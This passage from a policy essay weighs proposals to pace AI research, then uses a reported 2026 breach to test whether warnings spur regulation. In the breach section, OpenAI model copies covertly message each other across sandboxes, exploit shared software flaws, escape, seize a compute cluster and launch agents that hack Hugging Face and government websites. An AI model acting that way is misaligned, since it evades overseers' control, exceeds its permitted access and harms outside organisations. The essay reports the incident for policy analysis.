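IFP finds support for the first. The length of software tasks that models can complete has doubled about every seven months, and in one open-ended safety project Anthropic's models improved performance by 97%, compared with 23% for two human researchers given similar time. In a simple forecast, METR predicts that AI will automate more than 99% of AI research tasks by 2032. But in August 2026 Epoch AI's benchmarks showed no recent acceleration in capabilities. METR's later estimate of Anthropic's acceleration weakens that objection, though it covers only one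 company.

The other two claims depend mostly on qualitative arguments. IFP takes the dangers seriously but complains that "pacing" could mean almost anything. Fist and Khan fear that frightened politicians will choose a bad version by default, such as a proposed ban on AI data centres. Such a ban would slow AI research but also deprive hospitals, companies and scientists of computing power for existing models.

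IFP would define pacing as a conditional rule. Experts would first specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would encourage it to move people and compute to safety research, to defences, or to spreading the benefits of existing models. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues remain unsure whether even this would do more good than harm, so for now they recommend only measures that meet five criteria:

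1. They target only AI development that could cause serious and irreversible harm.
2. They slow the spread of existing capabilities as little as possible.
3. They cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if automated AI research never becomes dangerous.
4. They don't put cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage.
5. They don't create a regulator that people are likely to misuse.

The 23 recommendations include incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers, tighter chip controls and better defences against cyberattacks and pandemics. CAISI would write guidelines for the "day after" a sudden jump in capabilities and get at least $84 million a year, less than Anthropic now spends on compute in a day. Other recommendations would speed up work on verification, a field with barely 50 people worldwide. Fist and colleagues warn that without better verification, pacing could become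 a euphemism for pausing, because inspectors couldn't check anything subtler than a pause.

Supporters of a slowdown can accept most of this list. Import AI (2026), the newsletter of Anthropic cofounder Jack Clark, welcomes it as a way to fit brakes to a car that has only an accelerator. The third criterion also avoids much of the dispute over premise 5, because people don't have to recognise the threat before adopting a measure that is worthwhile anyway.

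The weak point is the time it takes to respond to a warning. If the length of tasks that models can handle doubles every seven months, it will quadruple while a government takes 14 months to respond to a crossed threshold. IFP asks how long policymakers would have but doesn't answer. Another difficulty, noted by a commenter on Fist and Khan's post, is that extending the American lead over China, one of IFP's seven goals, seems to require more of the frontier research that pacing is supposed to restrain.

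### The breach of Hugging Face

The events of 2026 provide a test of the idea that an emergency makes action politically cheaper.

During training and internal testing, OpenAI ran many copies of its models in sandboxes, closed environments meant to isolate each copy. According to Fist and Khan, the copies found ways to communicate and exchanged hundreds of thousands of messages. They discovered flaws in software they could all access, shared ways to exploit them, and escaped. They then took control of an OpenAI computing cluster and used it to create a swarm of agents with internet access. In July the swarm hacked several organisations, including Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

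*The Pacing of the Frontier* reports that OpenAI trained models for months while the models could use what amounted to a shared message board, and that it noticed only after the attack. This is a difficulty for premise 5 and equally for any plan to wait for clear signs of danger, since even the developer, with full access to its own systems, failed to recognise the problem early.

### What changed after the breach

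Soon after the breach, people inside the companies made much blunter statements. In early September OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10% and said the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Axios also quotes a New York legislator, Alex Bores, who pointed out that OpenAI had worked to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory audits in several states.

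Some companies also acted. In addition to the pauses in August, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models on 25 September, after disclosing that its agents had also reached American and Australian government websites. Three days later it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Altman, like Amodei, promised to admit outside evaluators. Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind praised Amodei's essay but did not make the same promise.

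Politicians also reacted quickly, at least with proposals and requests. By 23 July, House members had unveiled a "kill switch" bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*, 2026). In September, senators from both parties demanded information from OpenAI (ABC News, *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup*, 2026). Some House Democrats asked the Speaker to delay the recess until Congress had passed safeguards (CBS News, *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*, 2026).

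Congress went home without passing any AI safety bills. Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two of them, and Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that there was no consensus and that the president still opposed regulation. According to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026), by late September the only AI measure with a plausible chance of passing before the election was a "relatively toothless" one on electricity costs.

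The White House chose a voluntary approach. On 29 September Trump, who had dismissed AI safety warnings as a "hoax" earlier that month, signed an accord with the leaders of six companies. The companies agreed to internal controls, oversight teams, outside auditors and an independent committee to review the findings. At the event, the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that a new task force, the Super Intelligence Force, then promised to assess AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, and that the Federal Trade Commission sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic. The companies have until 31 December to hire their auditors, and until January to set control standards and arrange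 board reviews (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

California did enact binding laws. On 9 September its governor signed SB 813 and AB 1405, which set up systems for certifying independent AI evaluators and registering auditors. But legislators had introduced both bills in early 2025, well over a year before the breach, so alarm over the breach may have helped the bills pass but didn't prompt them.

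### What the warning bought

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project's median forecast for AI that beats top experts was July 2027, a year away. By early December, about five months had passed. By then, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused some training for weeks, six companies had promised to hire auditors, and Congress had several bills to consider. Research continued during the pauses, so the incident has so far delayed such AI by much less than the time that has passed since it happened.

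The bills are much stronger than earlier ones. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three that would each create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act, the strongest, would also put government evaluators inside AI companies and could effectively ban fully automated AI research. It has a Republican sponsor, and none of the three would override stricter state laws, which would have been hard to imagine a few months earlier.

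Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect 18 months after it passed. If Congress passed it in January 2027, they would start in July 2028, a year after the AI Futures Project's median date and seven months before ronbodkin's later one. The power to order an emergency halt would apply almost immediately, so the law could still help in a crisis, but only with its bluntest measure.

Passing it that soon also looks unlikely. Democrats won at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats in November, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). That is too few senators to end a filibuster, and too few votes in either chamber to override a veto. Voters do seem to care. In an exit poll cited in *US Midterms Results Present 'Real Moment for Change'* (Hendrix, 2026), 56% called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice. But the question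 combined the two, and many of those voters may have been thinking of electricity bills or a building site near their homes.

An unrelated scandal shows that Washington can move fast. On 29 October The New York Times reported that American intelligence officials believed a former executive of Megaspeed was a Chinese intelligence asset with close ties to Nvidia's chief executive. The Commerce Department issued its new rule on chip rentals 18 days later. The department already had the legal power to do so, and being tough on China was popular in both parties. After the breach of Hugging Face, no agency had a comparable power over AI training. An emergency can make existing powers easier to use, but it doesn't quickly create new ones.

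One incident is weak evidence, and the breach hurt nobody. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* argues that political will could change dramatically as AI transforms the world, and that governments have made efforts on the necessary scale before. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) likewise calls it premature to give up on legislation, and reports that California has proposed emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside AI companies. A more harmful incident might well make Congress act faster. But nobody can count on a warning that is frightening enough to change the law and comes early enough for the new law to help.

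### Which problems can wait

MacAskill and Moorhouse consider an even stronger case for waiting. A misaligned superintelligence would take over, so other preparations wouldn't matter, and an aligned one could solve the remaining problems better than people can today. On this view, alignment is the only thing worth working on now. They accept this reasoning for some problems. For instance, if AI is about to speed up drug discovery enormously, a chemist searching for new drugs by hand today helps only until that AI arrives.

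They put nanotechnology in this group. They expect it to come late in the burst of technological progress that advanced AI would start, so they see limited value in preparing for it now, though they want at least a few people to develop expertise. This is a reasonable way to divide scarce effort, but it depends on an aligned superintelligence arriving before the first dangerous replicator and on the right people being able to use it. Rules against foraging replicators take little effort and would still be worth keeping in case the superintelligence doesn't arrive first.

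Other problems can't be left for a superintelligence to solve because they arise before one can help. A small group might use AI of intermediate ability to seize control of a country or a company. A later superintelligence couldn't easily restore the balance of power, since that group would control it. Opportunities to shape lasting rules can also close. Governments are negotiating norms for autonomous weapons and outer space now, and these could last for decades, as the last major space treaty has for nearly 60 years.

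Some solutions are slow even with clever advisers. Treaties take years to negotiate, and politicians serve fixed terms. Even during the pandemic, American regulators waited almost a month after the trial results to hold a key meeting on the Pfizer vaccine, possibly because they had to announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the last century's history running ten times as fast. The Cuban missile crisis would then have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to answer the Soviet ultimatum. If AI speeds up events but not institutions, there will be less time between a clear warning and the last chance to act, so waiting for the warning will be riskier.

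The last exception is agreements that are possible only while nobody knows who will win the race to superintelligence. The United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's future resources to a 20% chance of controlling everything, so both could gain by promising in advance to share. Once one of them has superintelligence, it has no reason to make that promise. Waiting normally has option value because a government can decide when it knows more, but a government that waits to learn who will win loses the chance to make this agreement.
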